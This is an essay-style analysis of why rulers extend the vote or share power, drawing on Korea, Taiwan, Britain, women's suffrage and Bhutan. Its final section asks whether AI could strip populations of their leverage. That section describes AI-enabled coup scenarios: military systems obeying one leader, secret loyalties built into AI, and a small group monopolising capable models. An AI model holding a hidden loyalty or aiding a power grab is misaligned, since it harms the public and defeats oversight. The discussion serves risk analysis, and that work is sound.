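Slater and Wong acknowledge the protests and the American pressure, but say that Roh's party conceded because it was fairly confident of winning. It probably had some confidence, because the opposition had two famous leaders, Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung, and Roh's promise to restore Kim Dae-jung's political rights made it likely that both would run. They did, and Roh won even though they took about 55% of the vote between them. But it is hard to believe that he would have made the offer without the protests that June. Fear explains the timing of the offer, and the hope of winning helps explain why the government didn't choose repression.

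South Korea's military had chosen force over elections seven years earlier. *If At First You Don't Succeed*, a study of the country's path to democracy, describes how protests and pressure from the Carter administration divided Park Chung-hee's government in 1979. Park's intelligence chief assassinated him, and a provisional government promised elections, but within months Chun had seized power. The regime was split in the way O'Donnell and Schmitter describe, but the officers who took over had no party that could have won them an election.

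The first elections that the incumbents did not control show how different their prospects were:

| Country | Contest | Result for the incumbents |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Parliament, June 1977 | Suárez's new party came first with 34% of the vote |
| South Korea | President, December 1987 | Roh came first with 37% |
| Poland | Open seats in the lower house, June 1989 | None of 161 |
| Taiwan | Open seats in the legislature, December 1989 | 94 of 130 |
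| South Africa | Parliament, April 1994 | The National Party came second with 20% |

Soong, who was running the Kuomintang's organisation by then, calls the 1989 result an unprecedented defeat, which suggests the party was used to much better results. The Kuomintang kept the presidency until 2000.

Slater and Wong's theory is less good at predicting which strong regimes will reform. They study twelve Asian countries and territories and consider all of them to have been strong enough to reform at some point, but only six did. They find that grouping the twelve by how they developed perfectly separates those that reformed from those that didn't. But there are only four groups of three, so this could easily be a coincidence. One of the six reformers is Japan, where democracy began under American military occupation. It is also much easier to identify the bittersweet spot once you know what the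 rulers did.

### Constitutions that rulers wrote on the way out

A ruling party that isn't sure of winning elections can try to write the rules before it leaves power. In their 2018 book, Albertus and Menaldo count 122 transitions to democracy between 1800 and 2006. In 80 of them (66%), the new democracy began under a constitution that the dictatorship had adopted. The share rose from 55% (18 of 33) before 1950 to about 70% afterwards. In 26 of the 80 cases, the democracy later replaced that constitution.

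The book lists many ways such a constitution can protect the old elite, such as giving extra seats to friendly districts, banning left-wing parties, letting the army veto laws, forbidding retroactive punishment or requiring a large majority for any amendment. General Pinochet's constitution for Chile, for instance, provided for appointed senators and a voting system that favoured the right, and let the army choose its own commander. These rules are hard to remove because their opponents may not agree on what should replace them. They also give the army a clear standard to enforce, so a government that breaks them risks a coup.

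Albertus and Menaldo, like Ansell and Samuels, stress that the rich have reason to fear an autocratic state. They add that dictators risk prison or death when their allies turn on them. A democracy whose constitution protects the elite may therefore be safer for them than the existing dictatorship. Such constitutions would also help explain why democracies, on average, redistribute no more than dictatorships.

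The clearest benefit is personal safety. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) looked at the last ruler before each of 113 transitions between 1875 and 2004, and recorded whether he suffered exile, prison or death within a year of losing office. This happened to 5 of the 54 who left behind a constitution from the dictatorship (9%) and to 14 of the other 59 (24%). (The paper gives 4% and 12%, which are shares of all 113.) None of the five was killed.

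Strong rulers are more likely both to impose a constitution and to be safe without one, so the gap may partly reflect their strength. Albertus and Menaldo try to address this by using state capacity and the strength of the legislature before the transition to predict which countries would inherit a constitution. This works only if a strong state and legislature protect a former ruler solely through the constitution, which seems doubtful.

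One year is also a short time, so Chun counts as unpunished even though a South Korean court sentenced him to death in 1996 for his part in the coup and the killing of protesters in 1980. The same trial sent Roh to prison. Both received pardons at the end of 1997, but neither could have thought the 1987 bargain had protected him.

The count of constitutions has a similar weakness, because it records when a constitution was adopted but gives little evidence of who shaped it. South Korea's is among the 80 because the country adopted it in 1987, while Chun was still president, but the opposition parties had negotiated its text, and it gave them the direct election they had demanded. Spain is also among the 80, though it replaced Franco's laws in 1978, little more than a year after its first election. Taiwan is not, although its old ruling party kept more power than those in any of the other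 four countries. South Africa is missing from the list of transitions, presumably because the book's definition of democracy requires parties to alternate in power and the ANC had won every election.

Elite bargains don't always produce a worse democracy. Negretto and Sánchez-Talanquer, in *Constitutional Origins and Liberal Democracy*, studied constitutions worldwide from 1900 to 2015. They argue that a constitution is likely to strengthen liberal democracy when several elites with different groups of supporters agree on it, because each wants protection in case another wins. On this view, a pact does harm when one side can dictate it, as Pinochet did in Chile.

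### Secure for how long?

In 1976, 1989 or 1990, most of these rulers could have kept power without reform for another year, and perhaps several, but they doubted they could do so indefinitely.

A made-up example shows why this can be enough. Suppose ruling alone is worth 10 a year to a regime, and competing in a democracy with good guarantees is worth 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, as in the earlier example, ruling alone forever is worth 100 and democracy is worth 50. Now suppose the regime faces no danger for three years, but expects a 30% chance of losing everything in each year after that. Holding on is then worth only about 47, less than democracy, so the regime should concede now, while it is still safe.

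This assumes that the opposition won't offer good terms later. If the same guarantees were still available in the fourth year, the regime should keep power for three more years and then concede, which is worth about 64. So an expected threat brings early reform only when rulers also expect their bargaining position to get worse. De Klerk seems to have reasoned this way. He pointed to neighbouring Rhodesia, whose white government had, in his view, missed its chance to negotiate and ended up doing so during a war.

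Some of these rulers faced more immediate danger than others. In South Korea, protesters were already in the streets. Poland's leaders could expect another wave of strikes at the next price rise, and South Africa's could expect another township revolt, with less foreign credit to help them survive it. Spain's government had a little more time. Chiang had the most, since nobody was about to overthrow the Kuomintang, but he had lost his main ally's recognition and could see his party's share of the vote slipping.

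That makes Taiwan the closest of the five to a secure elite giving up real power, and even there the rulers were reacting to decline. Slater and Wong write that concessions are "extraordinarily unlikely" without some warning of trouble. In 2012 they thought Singapore's ruling party was in an ideal position to reform, because it had just suffered a mild setback at the polls and would still have won a fair election easily. Ten years later it had not reformed, and their book explains that a regime as strong as Singapore's is unlikely to do so until it receives much worse news.

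## Have rulers shared power without being threatened?

Singapore's rulers were secure and did not reform, while those of Spain, Poland and South Africa could at least foresee trouble. But some scholars argue that elites have extended the vote for reasons other than the threat of unrest. In their accounts, the elite wanted better government, one faction wanted allies against another, or people came to think it was wrong to deny others the vote.

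These explanations differ in what the rulers needed from the people they let in. *Dynamic Enfranchisement* (Jack and Lagunoff, 2003) presents a general model of this. In each period, the median of those who already have the vote sets policy and can widen the franchise, which hands the next decision to a poorer voter. Citizens make private choices, such as how hard to work, how much to save or whether to join a revolt. Jack and Lagunoff prove that the deciding voter widens the franchise if and only if he would be better off if citizens did more of these things. If their choices made no difference to him, he would keep his power, since he can already set any policy he likes.

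Under this rule, a ruler might extend the vote for several benefits, including calming a revolt and encouraging investment. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) describes an elite that would profit if excluded people invested more, but cannot persuade them to invest just by promising to leave their gains alone. It therefore extends property rights to them, which is a smaller sacrifice than sharing the government. In the paper's model, this is harder in countries with many separate identity groups. The paper contrasts Sierra Leone, which has no ethnic majority, with Botswana, which is more uniform and much more successful.

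### Favours and public goods

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, give a reason for an elite to widen the vote even if the excluded have no power over it. Politicians can win support by giving particular voters favours, such as jobs, contracts or cash, or by providing a *public good*, a benefit such as clean water that reaches everyone and can't be reserved for supporters. As the electorate grows, the same money spent on favours buys a smaller share of the vote, so politicians have more reason to offer public goods. Members of the elite who were not getting favours gain from this shift.

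Their numerical example is easiest to follow with 100 people who have £1 each. Fifty of them, the elite, can vote. The government can tax all £100 and either give it to chosen people or spend it on a public good worth £3 to each person. Two parties compete for votes. One announces its policy, the other sees it and announces its own, and each voter chooses whichever party offers him more.

Suppose the first party promises the public good. The second can offer £3.03 each to 33 members of the elite, which uses up the £100, and win by 33 votes to 17. The other 17 members of the elite and the 50 people without a vote pay their tax and get nothing. The first party can foresee this, but it would do even worse by promising money, because its rival could offer nothing to one or two voters, offer slightly more to all the other voters, and win nearly every vote.

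If all 100 people can vote, buying 33 votes is no longer enough to win. The second party's best reply is to promise the public good too, and the parties tie.

| | Only the elite votes | Everyone votes |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that £100 can buy | 33 of 50 | 33 of 100 |
| Winning policy | Favours | Public good |
| Each of the 33 favoured members of the elite | £3.03 | £3 |
| Each of the other 17 members of the elite | £0 | £3 |
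| Each of the 50 people outside the elite | £0 | £3 |

In an elite of 50, 17 members would gain £3 each from reform and the other 33 would lose three pence each. If nobody knows in advance who will be among the 33 who do better without reform, each member can expect £2 on average without reform and £3 with it, so they all prefer reform.

The result holds only if the public good is worth between £2 and £4 a head. If it were worth less, the elite would do better to divide the £100 among themselves. If it were worth more, politicians would provide it without any reform, because £100 would buy fewer than 25 votes, which is not a majority even of the elite.

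Lizzeri and Persico's full model is more realistic, because voters also have party loyalties. Parties spend their favours on the groups that change sides most easily and neglect the loyal ones. A party that tried to win over neglected voters with more public goods would lose more floating voters than it gained. When there is no useful public good, the whole elite opposes reform, because new voters would only claim a share of the same money. As the public good becomes more valuable, less money is left for favours and more groups go without them. Above a certain value, a majority of the elite wants a wider franchise, though the group that parties court most never does.

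The argument holds only if the new voters are no easier to sway than the old ones, since otherwise parties would direct favours to them instead. That is plausible if politicians can choose whom to admit. Parties also have little incentive to propose the reform, because the voters who want it are the loyal ones. In the model, reform passes only if those voters care enough about the future to abandon their party over it.

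The deciding voter in Jack and Lagunoff's model would not need any of this, because he already gets the policies he wants. The elite in Lizzeri and Persico's model has all the votes but still can't get good government, because the parties compete for the wrong part of the elite. It only needs the people it gives the vote to be numerous and to use it.

### Did the British elite want better drains?

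Lizzeri and Persico think the rapid growth of British cities made public goods valuable enough for the elite to favour extending the vote. Bradford's population grew by 78% in the 1820s and Manchester's by 47%. Few cities had proper sewers or filtered water. In the 1830s life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 years, and cholera killed about 32,000 people in England in 1831 and 1832, while Parliament was debating the Reform Bill. Epidemics that began in the poor districts of London spread to the rich ones, so wealthier people also had reason to want them stopped.

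Public spending changed as the model predicts. Local government's share of government spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase paid for sewers, water and paved roads. Excluding wars, total government spending did not grow as a share of the economy. Poor relief fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century, which counts against the view that extending the vote was a promise of redistribution. Lizzeri and Persico acknowledge that money transfers rose after the 1890s, and that direct taxes on the better-off were already rising from 1870.

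Their best evidence comes from the bodies that handed out poor relief. Before 1818 some parishes decided on relief in open meetings, and crowds of poor people came to vote for more of it. Laws of 1818–19 and 1834 gave wealthier property owners up to six votes each, and substantial tax increases now needed the consent of two-thirds of the owners. So while Parliament was extending the vote in parliamentary and town council elections, it was restricting the vote on money for the poor. An elite that had come to believe in democracy, or that wanted to reassure the poor about future payments, would hardly have done this. But it fits an elite that wanted clean streets, and also the middle class Ansell and Samuels describe, which wanted to protect its property.

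Some reformers complained about favours long before the Swing riots. In 1822 Lord John Russell compared MPs' votes on spending he thought wasteful. Those from boroughs with fewer than 500 inhabitants had supported it by 19 votes to 1, while those from boroughs with more than 5,000 had opposed it by 66 to 47. Before the 1832 Reform Act, a man who had voted Tory was almost as likely to vote Whig as Tory at the next election, which suggests that votes went to the highest bidder. Afterwards, voters mostly stayed with one party.

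The timing of the spending supports this argument less well. Most of the investment in public health came after the Act of 1867. Local authorities asked for £11 million in cheap government loans for sanitary work between 1848 and 1870, and for £84 million between 1871 and 1897. Some historians blame the delay on the shopkeepers who ran the councils and hated paying for improvements. If they are right, the reforms of the 1830s gave power to people who opposed spending on sanitation, and it took a second extension of the vote to overrule them. Cities might also have built sewers as they grew richer and more crowded, whoever had the vote.

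The argument also has a gap, because Parliament could have reformed town councils without reforming itself. Lizzeri and Persico reply that people at the time saw the two reforms as a single project. Joseph Parkes, the secretary of the royal commission on town government, called council reform the "steam engine" for the mill that parliamentary reform had built. But most of the statements Lizzeri and Persico quote about public works date from 1835, after the franchise had changed, and the earlier ones are mainly about corruption.

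Evidence from other countries is mixed. Przeworski did not find the effect outside Britain, and *Conquered or Granted?* also warns that researchers can't identify how far suffrage extensions caused later changes in public finances. Lizzeri and Persico cite a study of western Europe from 1830 to 1939 by Aidt, Dutta and Loukoianova, which found that giving poorer people the vote left total spending unchanged but moved it towards public goods. That finding supports their account of what reform did, but does not show that the elite reformed for that purpose.

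Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution helped to bring about reform in Britain, alongside the elite's desire for public works such as drains. They say that neither explanation is complete. The prospect of better drains may have made reform easier to accept for people who also feared unrest.

### Recruiting voters against a rival

In Lizzeri and Persico's account, politicians' favours divide the elite. Llavador and Oxoby (2004), in *Partisan Competition, Growth and the Franchise*, start instead from an existing division between landowners and industrialists. They call the landowners' party conservative and the industrialists' party liberal.

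The dispute is over a tax that pays for things industry needs, such as railways, schools and a national market. Landowners want no tax, because they would pay for it and get nothing back. Industrialists want a moderate one. Industrial workers want one too, since it raises their wages, while farm workers gain less from it and may want none. Both parties offer whatever the median voter wants, so a party can't improve its chances of winning by changing the franchise. But the party in power can change who the median voter will be by deciding who votes next time.

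Suppose a country of 100 people has 10 landowners, 15 industrialists and 75 workers. If only the landowners and industrialists vote, the median voter is the thirteenth of the 25, counting up from those who want the lowest tax. He is an industrialist who wants less tax than most of the others do. The liberals can make the typical industrialist the median voter by admitting ten industrial workers, who balance the ten landowners. They should stop there, since admitting more industrial workers would push the tax higher than the industrialists want.

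The conservatives' choice depends on how many workers are on farms. If 45 of the 75 workers are on farms and want no tax, universal suffrage gives the landowners' side 55 votes out of 100, and the conservatives should support it. If only 25 are on farms, the conservatives should oppose giving any workers the vote. They should never want a partial extension, because the vote depends on income, so the better-paid industrial workers would get it first.

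This explains why a conservative government might give the vote to more people than a liberal one. Bismarck gave men equal votes in the North German Confederation in 1867 and kept them when it became the Empire. The workers' movement was still small and had not forced him to. He expected peasants to follow their landlords' wishes and outvote the liberals in the towns. After socialists began to win seats, he brought in laws against them in 1878. The welfare schemes that Acemoglu and Robinson discuss, including workers' insurance, came later, when on this reading he was afraid of the workers.

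Llavador and Oxoby find similar calculations in several of the eleven countries they examine. Chile's conservatives helped extend the vote to poorer rural men in 1874, expecting their support. In Denmark the Liberals came to power in 1901, and their leader J. C. Christensen later blocked changes to the franchise that he thought would help other parties. France's conservatives took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850. A faction that widens the franchise for advantage can narrow it for the same reason, so people who gain the vote this way cannot rely on keeping it.

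Britain is a harder case. Acemoglu and Robinson reject the idea that parties there widened the vote to win elections. Their main evidence is that the Conservatives lost the 1868 election, straight after passing the second Reform Act. The defeat alone proves little, because a party can gamble and lose, but the Conservatives should have expected it. Their supporters were mostly in the countryside, and the Act increased the number of voters by 45% in the counties and 145% in the towns. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as inevitable by then, and each wanted to be the one to write it. Disraeli did limit the number of seats that moved from the counties to the towns.

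They also say, misleadingly, that the Liberals lost the election of 1885 after passing the third Act. The Liberals won far more seats than the Conservatives and fell just short of a majority, and they did especially well in the counties, where the Act had created most of the new voters. The idea that a party widens the vote to help itself fits 1884 much better than 1867.

Llavador and Oxoby reply that they are describing groups whose economic interests coincide, not politicians who hope for gratitude, so the 1868 election result does not count against them. But the Act itself does, because in their model conservatives never support a partial extension of the vote, and liberals favour town workers over farm workers. In Britain, a Conservative government passed a partial extension that mostly enfranchised town workers, and a Liberal government gave the vote to farm labourers. Llavador and Oxoby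 list Britain among the countries that fit their model and leave the details to Lizzeri and Persico.

The people a faction recruits need to be numerous and to want roughly what it wants, but they do not need to be dangerous. The two factions also need to settle their disputes by counting votes. The faction is safe from the people it lets in, but it could still lose to its rivals.

### Votes for women

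Women in the nineteenth century could not have overthrown the state, and most of them did not get the vote by threatening to. If rulers ever widen the franchise on principle, we should see it in the history of women's suffrage.

Acemoglu and Robinson concede that rulers have shared power without being threatened. They think British women won the vote in 1918 and 1928 mostly because attitudes towards women changed. They acknowledge that the suffragettes destroyed letter boxes, cut telegraph wires and bombed railway stations, and that their leader Emmeline Pankhurst claimed "Parliament never grants reform unless it is terrorised", but they do not think this amounted to a serious threat of revolution. They add that votes for women did little to move money from rich to poor, so the elite had less reason to resist and values could decide the matter.

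They reject the idea that changing values also explain why poorer men got the vote, because the timing doesn't fit. Rousseau and Paine were read across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so the spread of ideas can't easily explain why Sweden and Germany democratized so much later than France and Britain. The same objection applies to women's suffrage. Mary Wollstonecraft published her defence of women's rights in 1792, but New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, France in 1944 and Switzerland in 1971. Citizens of all three countries could read much the same books. If changing values led politicians to give women the vote, something else must have determined when they did it.

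Teele thinks party competition led politicians to give women the vote. Politicians in a close contest needed to know that women would vote for them. A strong women's movement could assure them of this, and it had an organisation that could bring the new voters to the polls. This helps explain why a legislature might reject the reform one year and accept it the next, as when the Liberals in Quebec came to see an advantage in it in 1939.

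The prospect of winning women's votes would also explain why conservatives so often conceded women's suffrage. Teele found that the heads of state in power when women got the vote in thirty-two countries were divided almost evenly between left, centre and right. In Chile, conservatives believed that the Catholic Church could deliver women's votes to them. Where a party feared that women would vote against it, it tried to limit which women could vote. Norway's first reform, in 1907, admitted only women with property, and Britain's, in 1918, left out younger and poorer women. In *Forging the Franchise*, Teele (2020) denies that progressive ideas won women the vote.

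Like politicians, women considered how new voters would vote. In countries with deep political divisions, some suffragists who believed in votes for women campaigned against the reform because they expected most other women to support their political opponents. In Britain, according to Teele (2015), *Militancy shines on the big screen*, the Act of 1918 owed a great deal to an alliance between Liberal suffragists and the young Labour Party. The tens of thousands of women in the peaceful part of the movement get less attention than the suffragettes, but they could help a party.

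Teele's argument is persuasive about timing and alliances. It explains less well why parties came to see women as possible voters. A party that was losing elections in 1850 had the same reason to look for new supporters as one in 1910, yet hardly any politician in 1850 proposed giving women the vote. In 1928, a Conservative government in Britain gave women the vote on the same terms as men. Only ten MPs opposed the bill at its main vote, and the Conservatives lost the next election. Party advantage can't explain why so few people in any party were still willing to object.

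Switzerland provides a better test, because the men who already had the vote decided the question in referendums. About two-thirds of them voted against giving women the vote in national elections in 1959, and about two-thirds voted in favour in 1971. An individual man had no seat to defend, but voting in favour meant halving the weight of his own vote. Between the two referendums, women organised and demonstrated, and the government embarrassed itself by proposing to sign the European Convention on Human Rights with an exception for women's suffrage. Swiss men were under pressure to be consistent, but nobody thought that women would seize the government if they refused. In the small canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men went on refusing women a vote in cantonal affairs until a federal court overruled them in 1990.

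Outside Switzerland, too, women usually had to ask. Dubois, in *Woman Suffrage and the Left*, points out that a women's movement demanded the vote in the overwhelming majority of countries before a government granted it. Teele names Turkey as an exception, where women got the vote without a mass campaign. But Turkey in 1934 was a one-party state, so its rulers gave up very little. (Some governments also gave women the vote in recognition of their work in wartime, which was closer to payment for a service than to principle.)

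Women's suffrage shows that a group with no power to overthrow its rulers can win a share of political power. Most of the men who granted it could have kept refusing for years. But they already had to answer to other voters, and they expected women to split between the existing parties much as men did. Few of them lost office by granting it, though they did lose some influence.

### The king who insisted on elections

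Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of well under a million people, became a parliamentary democracy in 2008 because its king, Jigme Singye Wangchuck, wanted it to. He had almost unlimited power when he took the throne in 1972. In 1998 he handed the daily running of the government to ministers approved by the National Assembly, and asked the Assembly to give itself the power to remove him by a two-thirds vote. In 2001 he ordered officials to write a constitution.

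Many of the king's subjects did not want a constitution. When he and his son took the draft around the country's twenty districts, people at the public meetings asked him to go on ruling. He answered that a good king was a matter of luck, and that a country shouldn't depend on one man it had not chosen. He abdicated in favour of his son in December 2006. The following spring the government held a practice election between four invented parties named after colours, so that people could learn how to vote. The yellow party, which had the king's colour, won nearly every constituency.

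In the real election of March 2008, almost 80% of voters took part. The two parties had similar programmes, and both leaders were former ministers of the king. One of them was the brother of the king's four wives, but his party won only two of the 47 seats, so a palace connection did not guarantee victory. The governing party has lost every general election since, in 2013, 2018 and 2024, and each government has left office peacefully.

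None of the explanations based on competition fits Bhutan. It had no parties in 1998, so nobody was trying to recruit voters against a rival. The king did not need the public to vote to get roads and schools built, since he was already building them. He may have thought that ministers who had to win elections would govern better in the long run, but a ruler who cares about that for its own sake is very close to acting on principle.

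Pressure from abroad is a more serious possibility. India paid for much of Bhutan's development and guided its foreign policy under a 1949 treaty, which the two countries revised in 2007. India absorbed the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975, after agitation against its ruler. Nepal's monarchy faced a Maoist rebellion from 1996, and Nepal abolished the monarchy two months after Bhutan's election. Bhutan's king could reasonably have concluded that Himalayan monarchies like his did not last. A constitution that his people accepted might protect both his dynasty and the country's independence.

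The dates weaken this explanation without ruling it out. The king began moving decisions to district committees in 1981, long before the rebellion in Nepal but after India annexed Sikkim. There is little sign that India pressed him to hold elections. It had worked comfortably with an absolute monarch for decades, and an elected government could have been less predictable.

There had been one serious challenge at home, in 1990, when members of the Nepali-speaking minority in the south demonstrated against new rules on citizenship, language and dress, and some demanded democracy. The government put down the protests, and around 100,000 people, perhaps a sixth of the population, fled or were driven out to camps in Nepal. The king was not giving in to the protesters when he held elections years later, because most of them were no longer in the country and could not vote. But their absence made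 it much safer for him to trust the remaining voters, and he did not share power with the refugees.

The monarchy also kept a good deal of power. Under the constitution the king commands the armed forces, appoints the senior judges on the advice of a commission, and chooses five of the 25 members of the upper house. He can send a bill back to parliament, although he must accept it if a joint sitting passes it again. He can call a referendum, and no court can try him. Parliament can't change the article that sets out his position without a referendum. Monks and nuns may not vote, and candidates for parliament need a university degree.

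But elected politicians govern Bhutan for now, and ministers answer to parliament and control the budget. The king must retire at 65, and parliament can remove him by a three-quarters vote for violating the constitution, if a referendum confirms it. He is popular and commands the army, so he could probably take his powers back if he tried. The reform has therefore rested partly on his willingness to leave it alone.

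### How far each case goes

Bhutan is the best evidence that a secure elite will share power. Its king gave up the right to govern, though he was in less danger than Chiang Ching-kuo was in Taiwan. The claim that rulers give up power only under threat is therefore false, unless India's annexation of Sikkim a quarter of a century earlier counts as a credible threat.

It could still be true that nearly all rulers share power only when threatened. Bhutan is one small country, and the decision there was largely one man's. A king with scruples can act on them without persuading anyone, whereas a cabinet or ruling party needs a majority, and most of its members stand to lose their jobs.

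Women's suffrage is the best evidence that people can gain power without being dangerous to rulers, and it has happened in many countries. But most of that evidence comes from governments that already faced elections. The party reforms of Bismarck and Gladstone also came from such governments, though Bismarck kept the real decisions out of voters' reach. These leaders could have kept the old franchise without losing power to a revolt, but they had rivals, and it is hard to see why they would have extended the vote without that competition.

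Lizzeri and Persico's case is the weakest as history, because the elite that wanted drains in 1832 had also just seen the 1831 riots in Bristol. As theory, it goes further than the others in one respect, because it requires neither generosity nor fear of the excluded. It does require an elite that suffers from the same problems as everyone else, such as cholera, and politicians who must win that elite's votes.

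An absolute ruler who faces neither elections nor an epidemic is left with two reasons to share power, his conscience and a long view of his dynasty's interests. Those were enough in Bhutan. Brunei's sultans, who were richer than Bhutan's kings and protected by British troops and later their own, have governed under emergency powers since 1962.

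## What made ordinary people a threat, and can AI take it away?

Most rulers have relied on large numbers of people to produce goods, pay taxes, fight wars, keep order and carry out decisions, and those people could sometimes stop cooperating all at once. Brunei's sultans needed little from their subjects because they had oil to pay for the state and foreign troops to guard it.

Four things in particular have made a population dangerous to its rulers. Workers can withdraw their labour, the state has to recruit its soldiers from the people, police and officials can refuse orders, and opponents can organise before the authorities notice. AI would have to remove each of these in a different way, and it is much closer to removing some than others.

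### Labour that workers can withdraw

In April 1893 fewer than 140,000 of Belgium's six million people could vote, and parliament rejected a proposal to give the vote to all men. The Belgian Workers' Party called a general strike. About 200,000 people stopped work, and the forces sent against them killed more than a dozen. A week later parliament gave every man over 25 a vote, with extra votes for men who had property or education. In 1902 the party called a bigger strike to get rid of the extra votes, but the government refused, and the strikers went back to work without winning any change.

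Strikes have also brought down rulers. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, chancellor of Germany. Millions of workers went on strike, Berlin lost its trains, gas and electricity, and Kapp gave up after four days.

Strikes fail when the employer can find replacements. In August 1981 about 11,000 American air traffic controllers ignored President Reagan's order to end a strike. He sacked them, and supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers kept enough planes flying to break the strike. AI could therefore weaken strikers' power long before it could do every job. A government would only need machines that could keep food, electricity, transport and payments going for longer than strikers could go without pay.

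Work gives people leverage beyond the ability to strike. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have looked after their citizens largely because they depend on taxing what those citizens earn. A government that taxes wages has a reason to want healthy, educated and reasonably contented workers. If AI systems produced most of the income, the government would have more reason to look after the AI industry.

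The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, suggests a way to tell whether this is happening. In 2022, taxes on company profits provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75%. Drago and Laine would start to worry when ordinary countries rely on AI companies for revenue much as these two rely on oil.

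There is little sign so far that AI is taking away ordinary people's economic importance. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that workers' share of US income fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues use a different data series and describe the share as stable at around 60% for over a century. On either measure workers still received more than half of all income, and the fall in the first series came before the present generation of AI. The 2026 paper also estimates that more automation would raise average wages for a while, even as workers' share of income fell.

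The labour share is a poor guide to the power to strike, however. In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days and won a pay rise of roughly 62% over six years. They were a tiny part of the workforce, and part of their strength came from heavy mechanisation, which left so much cargo dependent on so few people. Partial automation can increase the leverage of the workers who remain. Von Knebel (2025), in *When We Are No Longer Needed*, expects strikes and threats to resign to lose their force once an AI agent is cheaper and better than a worker, but he notes that some earlier technologies gave workers more bargaining power by making them more productive. However, a government can buy off a few thousand essential workers without giving anything to the rest of the public.

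In December 2026 AI agents were doing long stretches of programming and office work, but no government had shown that it could run its ports, hospitals and power grid during a national strike. The power to withhold work may also pass from workers to a handful of executives, who could use it like a general strike. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a future in which a few companies supply most of the world's mental labour and could cut off a country that displeased them.

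### Soldiers whom the state must recruit

Sweden introduced conscription in 1901, and campaigners demanded "one man, one rifle, one vote". Nearly all Swedish men won the vote in lower house elections a few years later. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was still drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research that explains such cases by the commitment problem, in which rulers can break their promises to soldiers once the war is over. A commander can force a man into uniform but cannot easily make him fight hard. Soldiers take more risks if they expect a share of what they are defending, and the vote is harder to take back than a promise of money. Von Knebel adds that most European laws granting universal suffrage came around the time of major wars, and that governments that taxed people to pay for wars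 faced demands for votes in return.

Conscription and voting reform often came at different times, though. Prussia conscripted its men from 1814, and until 1918 its voting system gave the rich far more weight than the poor. France began conscription in 1798 and established lasting male suffrage only in 1848. Japan introduced conscription in 1873. The samurai, as Carvalho notes, lost their place in society when peasant conscripts with modern rifles proved better soldiers, but most of the men Japan could call up did not get the vote until 1925. Britain passed its first three Reform Acts without conscripting anyone. It seems that rulers can compel military service for decades without giving much in return, and that they concede more in a long war they might lose, as Britain's did in 1917 and 1918.

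Ordinary people's leverage as soldiers was already shrinking before AI. In a study of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000, the political scientists Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that railways made very large armies possible in the nineteenth century, and that accurate long-range weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. The United States ended the draft in 1973, and most of western Europe had followed by 2011, yet none of these countries took the vote away from the young men they no longer drafted. So a democracy can outlast its mass army by at least half a century, but this has only happened while governments still needed people's work and taxes.

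To remove what is left of this leverage, AI would have to let a state win a war with few willing people, including those who repair, supply and guard the machines. Von Knebel considers the automation of weapons well under way and cites Lavender, a system Israel used in Gaza. The example is weak because Lavender selected people as targets, but human officers approved the strikes and pilots carried them out. The officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, which suggests how little control humans can end up exercising, but the army still needed them.

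The war in Ukraine shows that even heavy use of drones is far from replacing soldiers. By 2024 both sides were using vast numbers of small drones, most of them flown by human pilots. That April, Ukraine was so short of infantry that it lowered the minimum age for drafting men from 27 to 25. Von Knebel accepts that drones won't entirely replace soldiers in the near term, but he expects them to reduce the number a government needs. That would be enough to weaken the case for giving soldiers political rights in return for their service.

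### Police and officials who can refuse

In February 1917, by the Russian calendar, troops in Petrograd fired on crowds protesting about bread and the war. The next morning soldiers of the Volynsky regiment refused to fire again and shot one of their officers. By evening much of the garrison had joined the revolt, and the tsar abdicated within days.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They argue this is partly because police and soldiers find it easier to side with a peaceful crowd than with people shooting at them.

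Like a strike, a refusal to obey orders works only when it spreads faster than rulers can find replacements. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the Chinese army's best units, declined to lead it against the demonstrators in Beijing. His superiors removed him, the unit went in under other officers, and the army cleared the city on the night of 3 June.

Officials can refuse as well. When Kapp sent to the German central bank for money in 1920, its staff would not pay out without a valid signature.

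Kulveit and colleagues say that a government's need for human police and soldiers restrains it in two ways. It can't do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individuals or whole units can also refuse particular orders. Obedient machines would weaken both restraints. They would also appeal to rulers who want reliable servants, since an AI system that stays under control doesn't take bribes or build up its own following.

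Anyone who wanted to seize a government has had to win over or neutralise many soldiers and officials. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state could deploy military systems that obey only him. A developer could build a secret loyalty into its AI systems that nobody notices until a crisis. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, design weapons and break into other people's computers.

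They don't think machines must be obedient in this way. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders could check them for hidden loyalties. An army of such machines might be harder to turn against the public than a human one. But its refusal would depend on the people who designed and checked the machines, whereas the Volynsky soldiers could change their minds on their own.

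Rulers can also reduce the risk of mutiny without replacing any police. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication about protest movements, points out that governments which arrest organisers early have less need for the brutal crackdowns during which soldiers are most likely to mutiny. *Digital Authoritarianism and Nonviolent Action*, a United States Institute of Peace report on China and Russia, similarly concludes that new technology makes public life easier for the state to monitor and gives protesters fewer chances to win over the regime's supporters.

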